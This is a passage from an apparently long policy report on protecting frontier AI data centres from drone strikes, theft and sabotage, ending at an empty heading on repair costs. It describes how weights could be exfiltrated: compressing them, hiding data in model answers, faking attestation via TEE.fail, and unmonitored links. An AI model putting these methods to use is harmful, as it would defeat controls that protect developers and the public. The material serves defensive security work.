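Guards, fences and searches only work against people who have to enter the site, but an attacker can destroy a data centre from hundreds of kilometres away. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in the 5 minutes that the SCIF rules allow guards to answer an alarm, and guards with rifles would have little chance of stopping it.

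Destroying a data centre does not give the attacker a copy of the model, so it appeals mainly to a state that wants to stop the owner from using the model. The owner can try to shoot down incoming missiles and drones (air defence), strengthen the site to survive a hit (hardening), spread the work over several sites (dispersal) or persuade the state not to attack (deterrence).

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

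On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with drones and missiles against neighbouring states. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented deliberate military attack on commercial data centres.

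Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to a notice quoted by 404 Media. The fire service then cut the power, including the generators. On 2 March, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had hit close to a facility in Bahrain (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, 2026). Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that Amazon found structural damage, disrupted power supplies and water damage from firefighting.

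AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones" so that the others can take over if one fails. According to Heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*, the strikes severely impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. Amazon listed 25 interrupted services and 34 others with problems. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

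A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took that whole region offline. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon's backup design could withstand. Most customers had already moved to other regions.

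*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude, but there is no public evidence that it used these three sites.

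*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew either. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. Iran could pursue those aims by striking a data centre that does no military computing, so keeping such work out may not be enough to protect a site.

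Amazon's data centres had guards, fences, cameras and alarms. Chan notes that such measures are meant for intruders and that more of them would have made no difference against the drones.

### Air defence and its price

After the strikes, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. But attackers can afford many more drones than defenders can afford interceptors. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation, asking who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. One small drone probably wouldn't destroy a site of that size, but it might shut the site down for a while.

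Even good air defence can fail against a large attack. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, and the enemy sends 30, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. On average, 1.5 drones would get through. The defenders could also run out of interceptors, after which every remaining drone would reach the site.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It says that reinforced construction, underground facilities, jamming and air defence are available but costly, and may not be reliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones. An enemy can also attack the site's power infrastructure, which may be far outside the defended area.

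### Why not put it underground?

Burying the server halls would protect the chips from small drones and many missiles. The Week's *Data centers* reports that some companies are building in underground bunkers hardened against nuclear attack. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* says the UAE is considering underground data centres.

But a large AI site can't go entirely underground because of its heat. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Carrying away the 295 megawatts of a site like Abilene takes about 7 tonnes of water per second, if the water warms by 10°C. Large cooling units on the surface then usually release the heat into the air. The transformers and power lines that supply the site are also mostly above ground.

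An attacker can therefore hit the equipment around the bunker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said that knocking out some of a data centre's chillers can take it fully offline. The chips, which are expensive, would survive, and the owner could restart them after repairs. Burial seems better at limiting the loss than at keeping the site running.

Hiding the site is no easier. UNIDIR compares the largest data centres to small cities. Anyone with satellite images can watch the construction, and power lines and waste heat would reveal a finished site even if its roof looked ordinary. Secrecy might still hide which building runs the most important model.

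### Spreading the risk

The Gulf strikes show that dispersal can fail when sites are too close together. The availability zones in an AWS region are separate, but all lie within 100 kilometres of one another. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but it didn't protect against a military campaign across the whole area. Customers with copies in other countries could carry on.

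Model weights are easy to disperse, since a 2-terabyte file fits on a few drives, but each additional copy gives thieves another target. A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the backups it stores in distant places and guarding the keys separately. It should also keep training checkpoints away from the training site, so that losing the site sets training back by days rather than months.

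The computing hardware is harder to move than the model. A company can run a finished model at many sites, and if one fails, users may notice only slower service. Training is harder to spread out because distance slows the traffic between accelerators. A developer with a single training site could save the model after a strike and still have nowhere to continue training it. If the computing were split equally among five sites, destroying one would remove only a fifth of it, but each site would need its own guards, cooling and air defence.

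### Does a military base help?

Some bases, but not all, have air defences, which might also cover a data centre. Restricted airspace keeps ordinary aircraft away, so defenders can more safely treat an unidentified drone as hostile, but it doesn't stop an attacker who ignores it. If the site is far from cities, defenders have more room to shoot and falling debris endangers fewer people.

A base may also already be an enemy target. Some of Iran's targets in the Gulf were US military facilities, and a near miss could damage a data centre beside one. Something similar may have happened to a data centre in Bahrain. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, while Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, finds it unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data centre.

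A site's exposure to missiles and drones probably depends more on which country it is in than on whether it is on a military base. Iran's drones could reach the Gulf, but they couldn't cross an ocean to a base in the American interior. Distance doesn't guarantee safety, though. In June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from lorries near air bases deep inside Russia and hit bombers parked there, despite the bases' guards and air defences. The bombers were easy to find, and an AI data centre is larger and can't be moved.

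### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Military use can also cost a data centre its legal protection. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects and allows them on "military objectives". The accepted definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the same rule binds them as customary law. An object is a military objective only if both of these are true:

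- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Just Security explains that a data centre's current and planned uses are the deciding factors. A contract between the owner and an army isn't enough, because the building itself has to serve military operations. A data centre that runs AI for planning attacks would meet the first condition, but one that trained the same AI before the war and has done only civilian work since would not.

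The second condition rules out attacks whose benefit is speculative. If an army has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one data centre may still give a definite advantage, though a smaller one. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a site is military must treat it as civilian. The attacker also has to settle this before attacking, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what was in it.

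If the army rents only some of the servers, the whole building can still become a military objective. Even then, the attacker must not strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian parts of an indivisible target as part of that harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so it would count damage to servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. Losing access to a bank account wouldn't normally count under either view, but deaths from a failure of medical services would.

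Just Security concludes that the Gulf strikes were unlawful if the data centres had no military use and almost certainly were not going to have any. It does not reach a verdict because too little is known about how armies used the data centres. US rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, which makes sensitive military use of these sites less likely.

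SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, says data centres should not be lawful targets, and wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Governments already have a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks. One such precaution is to keep military computing in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.

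A data centre on a base could remain civilian if it served only civilian customers, but an enemy would have more reason to suspect military use and would struggle to check, because cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building. Moving a commercial AI site onto a base might therefore make an attack more likely, even if the military never used its computers. A site that already runs military AI has less legal protection to lose and may benefit more from the base's defences.

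### Threatening data centres to prevent a race

Some strategists think leaving AI data centres vulnerable could be useful. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

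The argument starts from the possibility of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system might use it to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could secretly degrade its training runs, or damage its data centres if that failed. A state that expects this response has less reason to bid for dominance.

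Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would place large AI data centres far from cities. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer civilians, so the threat of one would be more believable and the strike itself less likely to start a wider war. They also want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to allow some transparency into data centres. A remote military base would suit this plan, though partly because an enemy could destroy the data centre there with fewer civilian deaths.

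Critics doubt that rivals could tell when to act, which is the central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Satellite images can reveal the number of buildings and help estimate their power use, but they can't show which model is training inside or whether researchers have found a much better method. A state that misjudged this could attack a harmless project or wait too long. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a US institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, identifies a related assumption, that there is a level of progress rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence.

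The threat may also be hard to believe. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about a contest between nuclear powers, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. Past sabotage mostly happened in wartime. The paper also raises the question of whether a state could sabotage a project repeatedly, since a single attack might only delay it. Wildeford's critique is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

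Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone endorses the idea, and that agreed measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but weaker evidence that the threat would make states hold back, because a state that expects an attack might hide its project or speed it up.

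### What heavier protection would change

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that this kind of deterrence largely depends on an intermediate level of security. Data centres must be secure enough to keep weights from criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. On RAND's scale, that would be roughly SL3. A site that achieved SL5 would stop most spies and saboteurs, and rivals would know less about what it was doing.

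Missiles would then become relatively more important. A rival that could no longer quietly ruin a training run might have to choose between accepting the other side's lead and openly bombing its territory. Bombing is much more likely than sabotage to start a war, possibly a nuclear one. The rival might also attack early, while the guarded site was still under construction.

Stopping theft could also make an attack more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state can hardly build a huge lead while its competitors can steal its models. If guards make theft impossible, a competitor that falls behind has one fewer way to catch up and more reason to attack the site. The paper says that nobody can currently prevent a missile attack by a well-resourced state, so guards alone wouldn't stop one.

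In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour the opposite approach to deterrence, which is to make the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks so that a rival has less to gain from trying. This may work better against a state that wants to cause a costly delay than against one that believes its survival is at stake, which might respond to stronger defences with a larger attack. The industry would also need far more than guards, including spare computing, power and cooling at sites that couldn't all be destroyed in one campaign.

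Agreed inspections might make strong guarding less alarming to rivals, who could learn something about a project without planting spies while the weights stayed protected. But the inspectors would work for the states most interested in stealing those weights, so guards would have to escort them, search them and limit what they saw, while still letting them see enough for their governments to believe the results.

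## How does guarding compare with other ways of protecting weights and chips?

Guards can't stop remote hacking, and they may not be able to tell whether a technician is repairing a server or tampering with it. To cover some of these gaps, a developer can keep the weights encrypted while the chips use them, limit how much data leaves the site, disconnect the site from outside networks, and keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people access them. None of these methods works well if an intruder can easily enter the building.

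### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

An accelerator has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and anyone who fully controls the machine at that moment can copy them. That could be the cloud company that owns the machine or a hacker who has taken over its operating system. Confidential computing is meant to stop either of them from copying the weights.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of accelerators. The server's main processor, or CPU, sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the operating system never holds. The accelerator starts in a matching protected mode. The hardware also encrypts the links between the CPU and the accelerators, and between accelerators.

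The machine then produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, in a process called attestation. A remote computer checks the signature against the chip makers' certificates, and the accelerator releases its session keys only if the check succeeds. The developer can withhold the key to the weights until then, so that only a machine that has passed holds the weights in readable form.

Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular, distinguish two uses of this technology. It can hide customers' data from the company that runs the model, and hide the model from the company that owns the machines. Irregular considers it promising as one part of a system for protecting weights.

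Confidential computing can only be one part of the protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, points out that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A flaw in approved software could still leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Current products cannot prevent this. One possible remedy is to allow only a small set of operations that engineers have checked both individually and in combination.

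Confidential computing is already on sale. In an industry survey reported by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations were using it in production and another 57% were piloting it. But the survey doesn't show how many AI developers use it to protect their weights.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Chip makers promise protection against hostile software, but largely exclude physical attacks by someone at the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the odd position this creates for a cloud customer, who has to trust the cloud company to secure its building while distrusting it to run the software, even though the same company usually does both.

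Two attacks published in 2025 showed how much depends on that trust. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which can extract secrets from memory protected by Intel's SGX technology. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, which can read and change such memory. Both attacks need physical access to the machine and were limited to systems with an older type of memory.

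In October the Georgia Tech and Purdue team followed with *TEE.fail*, an attack that works on the newer memory in current servers and defeats the latest protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. That would fit the budget of an OC1 attacker, the weakest class on RAND's scale, although an amateur would probably lack the skill to use it.

The attack also affects AI accelerators. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the CPU's protections to establish trust, so the researchers could use keys taken from a CPU to fake the accelerator's attestation. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could then run AI work without any of the protections that the attestation is supposed to confirm. The Hacker News also reported that there were no known uses of the attack outside research.

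The chip makers didn't dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice named after the paper, repeats that the company's protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Replying to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) said that a setting on newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

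These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, but they leave a problem for a developer who rents machines in other people's buildings. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that a robust fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware and that waiting for one isn't realistic as of 2026. Intel had a consumer version that resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued it partly because of its performance. AMD has begun to narrow what it excludes. For now, though, protection against someone with tools has to come mainly from the building's security.

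### Guards and encryption need each other

Guards can keep attackers from physically tampering with a machine, which confidential computing cannot do by itself. But an attacker may not need to touch a machine inside the guarded site. He could buy a similar server, break its protection at home and then pass it off as one of the developer's machines. If the developer's system accepted the server, it might send it the weights and the key to decrypt them.

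Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a site issue a certificate for each of its processors, tied to the processor's unique number. Another organisation's machine would then fail the check, even if it were the same model. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. Intel offers a similar tool for its own processors.

Such a certificate shows who manages a machine, but not how well they guard it. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines through poor management or tampering before delivery. A company could hold valid certificates for servers in a building where nobody answers an alarm for half an hour, so a developer would still have to inspect the site.

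Encryption complements guarding by limiting what guards and technicians can steal. To read the weights, a guard who pockets an encrypted drive would still have to tamper with a running machine or get the key from someone else. Tampering takes longer and requires more skill than pocketing a drive, so a colleague or an inspector has a better chance of noticing it.

Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to protect themselves even if an attacker controls the CPU or physically attacks the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the CPU for memory isolation and for checking code. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the CPU. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

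### Making the exit too narrow for the model

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the site. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reason this works. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network. This is true whichever flaw a hacker exploits, so the developer doesn't have to identify the flaw in advance.

The size of the weights makes this practical. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it out takes:

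At 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion / 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 16 trillion / 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

A thief could copy the model overnight over the faster connection but would need six months over the slower one. That would give the defenders six months to notice, and open-weight models might match the stolen one before the theft finished. These figures assume that the thief takes up the whole connection, which would be hard to hide if anyone else was using it.

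A limit on data transfer can be a physical property of the equipment. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a network cable can carry only so much data, even if someone has bypassed every security rule in the software. Thiergart and colleagues require such a hardware limit for machines with direct access to the weights, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects an attempted theft.

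The limit has to cover every route out of the facility. IAPS warns that weights could leave through the main network, the network administrators use to manage the servers, or a hidden channel. A 1-megabit limit on the main connection is useless if the management network has a forgotten 1-gigabit link to the internet. Attackers who can steal from ten sites at once, each with its own 1-megabit limit, need only 18.5 days to take the weights.

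*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, but shows that thieves can compress the weights before sending them. A developer should base the limit on the compressed size. If thieves could halve the file, sending it would take 93 days instead of 185.

### A drive is faster than a cable

A data limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A technician who takes 10 minutes to leave the building with a 2-terabyte drive moves data at about 27 gigabits per second, or 27,000 times faster than the 1-megabit-per-second connection. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, notes that weights have to leave either physically or through the internet connection, so limiting the connection fully protects them only if the physical security is perfect.

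The best-known proposal for upload limits makes the same assumption. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) describes a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance. After the weights arrive, nothing physical leaves except people, whom guards search and scan. Maintenance staff might work in groups of five who watch one another. Several independent devices count the data going out, and they are made by different processes in case one has a hidden backdoor.

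Greenblatt, the idea's main advocate, guessed that it had about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to get past the physical security, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He isn't a security expert and presented these as rough personal estimates.

Data limits also don't protect anything small, such as an encryption key. A 1-megabyte document describing a new training method would take only 8 seconds to send out at 1 megabit per second. A hacker could also leave the weights where they are and secretly use the model on the developer's machines. That is less harmful than losing a copy, because the developer can stop it once someone notices.

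### Why customers strain the limit

Every answer to a customer uses some of the permitted data. If each user receives 50 tokens per second and each token takes 4 bytes, each user needs 1,600 bits per second, so a 1-megabit-per-second connection can serve 625 users at once. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can serve 625,000, but a thief who controlled it could steal the model in a few hours.

Redwood Research suggests compressing the answers by placing copies of a weaker model on both sides of the boundary to predict what the stronger model will write. When the predictions are good, very little data has to cross. In an optimistic case, each token might need only 0.1 bits, and the 1-megabit connection could then serve 200,000 people instead of 625. This estimate ignores the extra data needed to label and deliver the messages. The developer would also have to accept the risk of losing the weaker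 model, since a copy of it sits outside the strictest protection.

Some data doesn't have to leave the facility. The customer already has the question, and the developer can keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside. Even so, a popular model may send out far more data over its lifetime than its weights contain. If the total is 1,000 times the size of the weights, a thief needs only 0.1% of the traffic to get them out.

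A thief could hide a model's weights in its ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1-terabyte model whose service sends out about 1 terabyte a day. A thief who controlled all the answers could get the whole model out in about a day.

One defence against thieves hiding data in a model's answers is to check those answers on a separate, isolated server. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a pseudorandom number determines which one it picks. The server can repeat the calculation with the same number and check whether the model would have given that answer. Small differences remain because hardware doesn't always round numbers in the same way, and a thief can still hide a little data in them.

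On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left the thief less than 0.5% of the traffic. In the 1-terabyte example, that is less than 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues tested models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, while leading models may have trillions, so the figure may not hold for them. The check also limits only leaks that go unnoticed. A thief who doesn't mind being caught could use thousands of servers at once and finish before anyone reacted. To prevent this, a developer would need an automatic way to cut the connection, but might hesitate to use it if a false alarm could disconnect millions of customers.

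*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests setting different output limits for different models. The most capable model would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the full text for the customer. Customers would get some of the stronger model's ability even though it sends out little data. This probably works better for questions with short answers than for long pieces of work, where the stronger model's contribution is harder to fit into a few bits.

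### Cutting the network connection

Network isolation removes the outside connection altogether. This stops hackers from reaching the machines over the internet, although malware has crossed air gaps on USB devices. The site still needs software, data and instructions from outside, so its designers have to plan how to bring these in.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses two layers. The outer layer is a private network with no connection to the internet. It can join several data centres and offices over encrypted lines. Each line has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

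This network contains smaller isolated groups of machines, called "Weight Enclaves", that can directly access the weights. They run only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Researchers can't log in and write code there, but they can experiment more freely in the outer network. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits its outgoing data.

Anything that arrives from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area. Automated systems check it for hidden attacks, and people review what the systems flag. These checks matter because training data can contain material designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available checks aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they leave the problem to future research.

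They are also unsure whether any long-distance line can be made safe from the most capable states. If it can't, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. They would need such drives between enclaves anyway, because a 2-terabyte file takes 185 days to cross a 1-megabit-per-second boundary. Training one model across several sites might become impractical, since the accelerators need to exchange results constantly. One speculative alternative is to send the results by courier once a day. The drives would also need guards in transit.

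Network isolation also relies on guards inside the building. A visitor who connects a small radio transmitter or an employee who plugs in a phone can undo it. Guarded sites use searches and escorts largely to prevent this.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND proposed secure inference data centres, which are SL5 sites for running finished models. The design combines several of these methods and has three main technical features.

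- Partitioning divides the system into separate parts, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the rest.
- Data diodes are links whose hardware can send data in only one direction. For example, one end of an optical link may have a light source but no sensor, so nothing can travel back.
- Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design follows its specification. RAND applies it to the rules for communication between the parts, and calls for its use on other components that need high assurance.

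The design has as few features as possible, and everything from the overall concept down to the circuits is built for this one purpose. Simple systems are easier to verify and give an attacker less to exploit.

A data diode can't distinguish answers from stolen data. A site that answers questions needs at least one outward link, and that link needs a data limit or a check on what it sends. A formal proof covers only what its specification describes. Proving that two parts of a system exchange data correctly doesn't show that a technician can't attach a device to one of them, so the site would still need guards.

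RAND writes that such centres could be built now with proven technologies. But it recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system is still unproven in practice. RAND also accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses. Fixed software seems especially awkward for a commercial developer, which may want to improve its systems every week.

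Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Applying STPA*, the talk that presented the *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature they could do without. Their design would tolerate delays and interruptions, which would suit an analyst waiting for a report but not someone chatting with an AI assistant. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". They gave no measurements, but if they are right, putting guards around an ordinary AI data centre can't make it an SL5 site.

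### Fewer copies and fewer people

The cheapest of the four methods is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. RAND recommended both in 2024. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing any given copy. If a developer has 20 copies and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With three copies, it is about 3%.

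The real benefit may be larger, because a developer protects some copies less well than others. A thief will look for the easiest one to steal, such as an old test copy on a researcher's machine. Guarding the main data centre is worth much less if such a copy exists, so a developer should probably search for stray copies before paying for more guards.

People can use a model without being able to copy it. In the SL5 draft, a researcher can send questions to a model in an enclave and receive the answers, but can't open the weights file. Some work requires direct access to the weights, including training and research into how a model works internally. The developer can run that work as approved programs inside the enclave and let only the results out, but researchers would no longer be able to try quick ideas directly on the weights.

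Having fewer copies also makes it easier to lose the model in a fire or an attack, so the developer still needs a few encrypted backups. Limiting access to fewer people makes each of them more valuable to a foreign recruiter, and a company with only three authorised engineers is short-staffed if two are ill.

### Comparing the methods

Chip off-switches make stolen or captured chips useless after a time, but they don't stop anyone from copying the weights and running them on other chips. O'Gara and colleagues treat licences for AI chips, which off-switches could enforce, as a future option.

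The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence above. "Users" includes the developer's own staff as well as its customers.

| Method | Attack it stops best | Readiness in December 2026 | Burden on users | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Break-ins and the removal of drives or chips | Long established, but no settled standard for AI | Searches, escorts and slow repairs for staff; little for customers | Guards ignore an alarm or arrive late; an insider has permission to enter |
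| Confidential computing | Copying by a cloud operator or a hacker who controls the operating system | On sale, but weak against physical attack | Little for customers; engineers find it harder to inspect a running system | Someone tampers with the hardware, or approved software has a flaw |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the whole model through the network | Equipment exists; hard to use for a large public service | Little during training; slow or restricted answers if many people share the limit | Someone carries out a drive, uses an unmonitored link or steals something small |
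| Network isolation | Hacking over the internet | Established in government; only a draft standard for AI | No direct public service; slow updates | Someone brings in an infected device or makes a connection by accident |
| Fewer copies and people | Theft of poorly protected copies; recruitment of staff with access | Available now | Researchers wait for access; backups need more care | A forgotten copy remains, or one of the few trusted people is a spy |
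| Off-switches | Long-term use of stolen or captured chips | Designs only | Regular authorisations; work stops if one fails to arrive | Someone steals the authoriser's key or finds a flaw shared by many chips |

### Which combination suits which job?

Developers can combine guards with the strictest limits on outgoing data during training, because a training run takes in a lot of data but has to send out very little until it ends. They can isolate the site and set a very low limit without disturbing customers. Guards and searches help stop people from carrying the weights out, and engineers can take encrypted backups off-site under escort. Redwood Research suggests training at a separate site with especially tight limits on outgoing data, then physically moving the finished weights to the site that will run them. Isolation works best if one site is large enough for the whole run. A developer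 that has to train across several sites may need to accept weaker isolation or much slower training.

The SL5 draft's two layers seem to suit internal use. The weights stay in a guarded enclave, while researchers work in offices on the private network. A few thousand employees need far less outgoing data than millions of customers do, and much of the model's work can stay inside. If the model mostly runs its own experiments, it might need to send out only a summary. The main remaining danger is the staff, so the developer should take particular care to limit who can approve software for the enclave.

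A public service can't be isolated from its customers. Confidential computing is most useful here because the developer often has to run the model in other companies' buildings. The developer should choose well-guarded buildings, accept only machines it can confirm are inside them, and set the tightest data limit on each site that its customers can tolerate. Checking the model's answers for hidden data would also help, once someone has shown that it works on the largest models. Even so, this combination leaves more routes open than the other two, and customers can still distil the model. A developer with a model too dangerous to lose could keep it for internal use and offer the public a weaker one.

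## What does guarding cost in money, time and research speed?

Hardened walls and armed guards can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but the chips inside a large AI data centre cost tens of billions. Strict security also slows or stops some research, which probably hurts a developer more than paying for the walls and guards.

### Building the walls

According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot, and smaller or more complex ones often cost more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that construction often costs more than $500.

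Those are total prices, whereas the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates the extra cost over an ordinary office. For a shielded American site of at least 50,000 square feet, the extra construction costs 1.4 times as much as the ordinary building. Security labour adds another 0.9 to 1.3 times the ordinary building's cost, largely because trained observers have to watch the builders.

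In the guidance's worked example, an unshielded 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an army headquarters costs an extra $202 per square foot for construction and $227 per square foot for security labour, or about $3.2 million in total.

The Corps had offices in mind, and its guidance expired in 2014, so scaling it up to a gigawatt data centre gives only a rough estimate. With the example's office cost of $252 per square foot and the middle of the range for security labour:

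Extra cost in 2012: $252 × (1.4 + 1.1) = $630 per square foot

Doubled to allow for inflation: about $1,250 per square foot

The floor area depends on how much of the site the developer hardens. If each rack draws 100 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs 10,000 racks. At 50 square feet per rack, including the aisles, the machine halls cover 500,000 square feet. A whole campus might cover 4 million square feet. The percentages below assume that the data centre costs $50 billion, a round number within the range of industry estimates, and that most of this is for chips.

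| Estimated cost of hardening | Machine halls only | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| At $500 per square foot | $250 million (0.5%) | $2 billion (4%) |
| At $1,250 per square foot | $625 million (1.3%) | $5 billion (10%) |

These figures could be too low for SL5. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that normal SCIF construction doesn't provide the strongest radio shielding, which the SL5 draft requires for racks that process the most sensitive models. If that shielding added $100,000 per rack, an invented figure, it would cost another $1 billion for the 10,000 racks. Cooling a sealed metal cabinet that draws 100 kilowatts could also be difficult.

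### Paying the guards

In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026), the Department of Energy requests $227.6 million for a year of security at Y-12 and $180 million for a year at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. That money pays for alarms, clearances and tracking nuclear material as well as guards.

The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $689.1 million for protective forces across all its nuclear weapons sites, or 53% of the $1,305.8 million for security. The tables don't list guards separately for each site, but if that share holds at each one, guards cost about $120 million a year at Y-12 and $95 million at Pantex. The total for guards is about a quarter higher than in 2025, partly because of higher pay.

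A $50 billion data centre that lasts five years costs $10 billion a year before electricity and staff. A guard force like Y-12's would add $120 million a year, or 1.2%. The cost of guards depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips, so splitting the same computing among five sites could raise the guard cost to $600 million a year. At a small pilot site, guards might cost more than the machines.

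### What a slow repair costs

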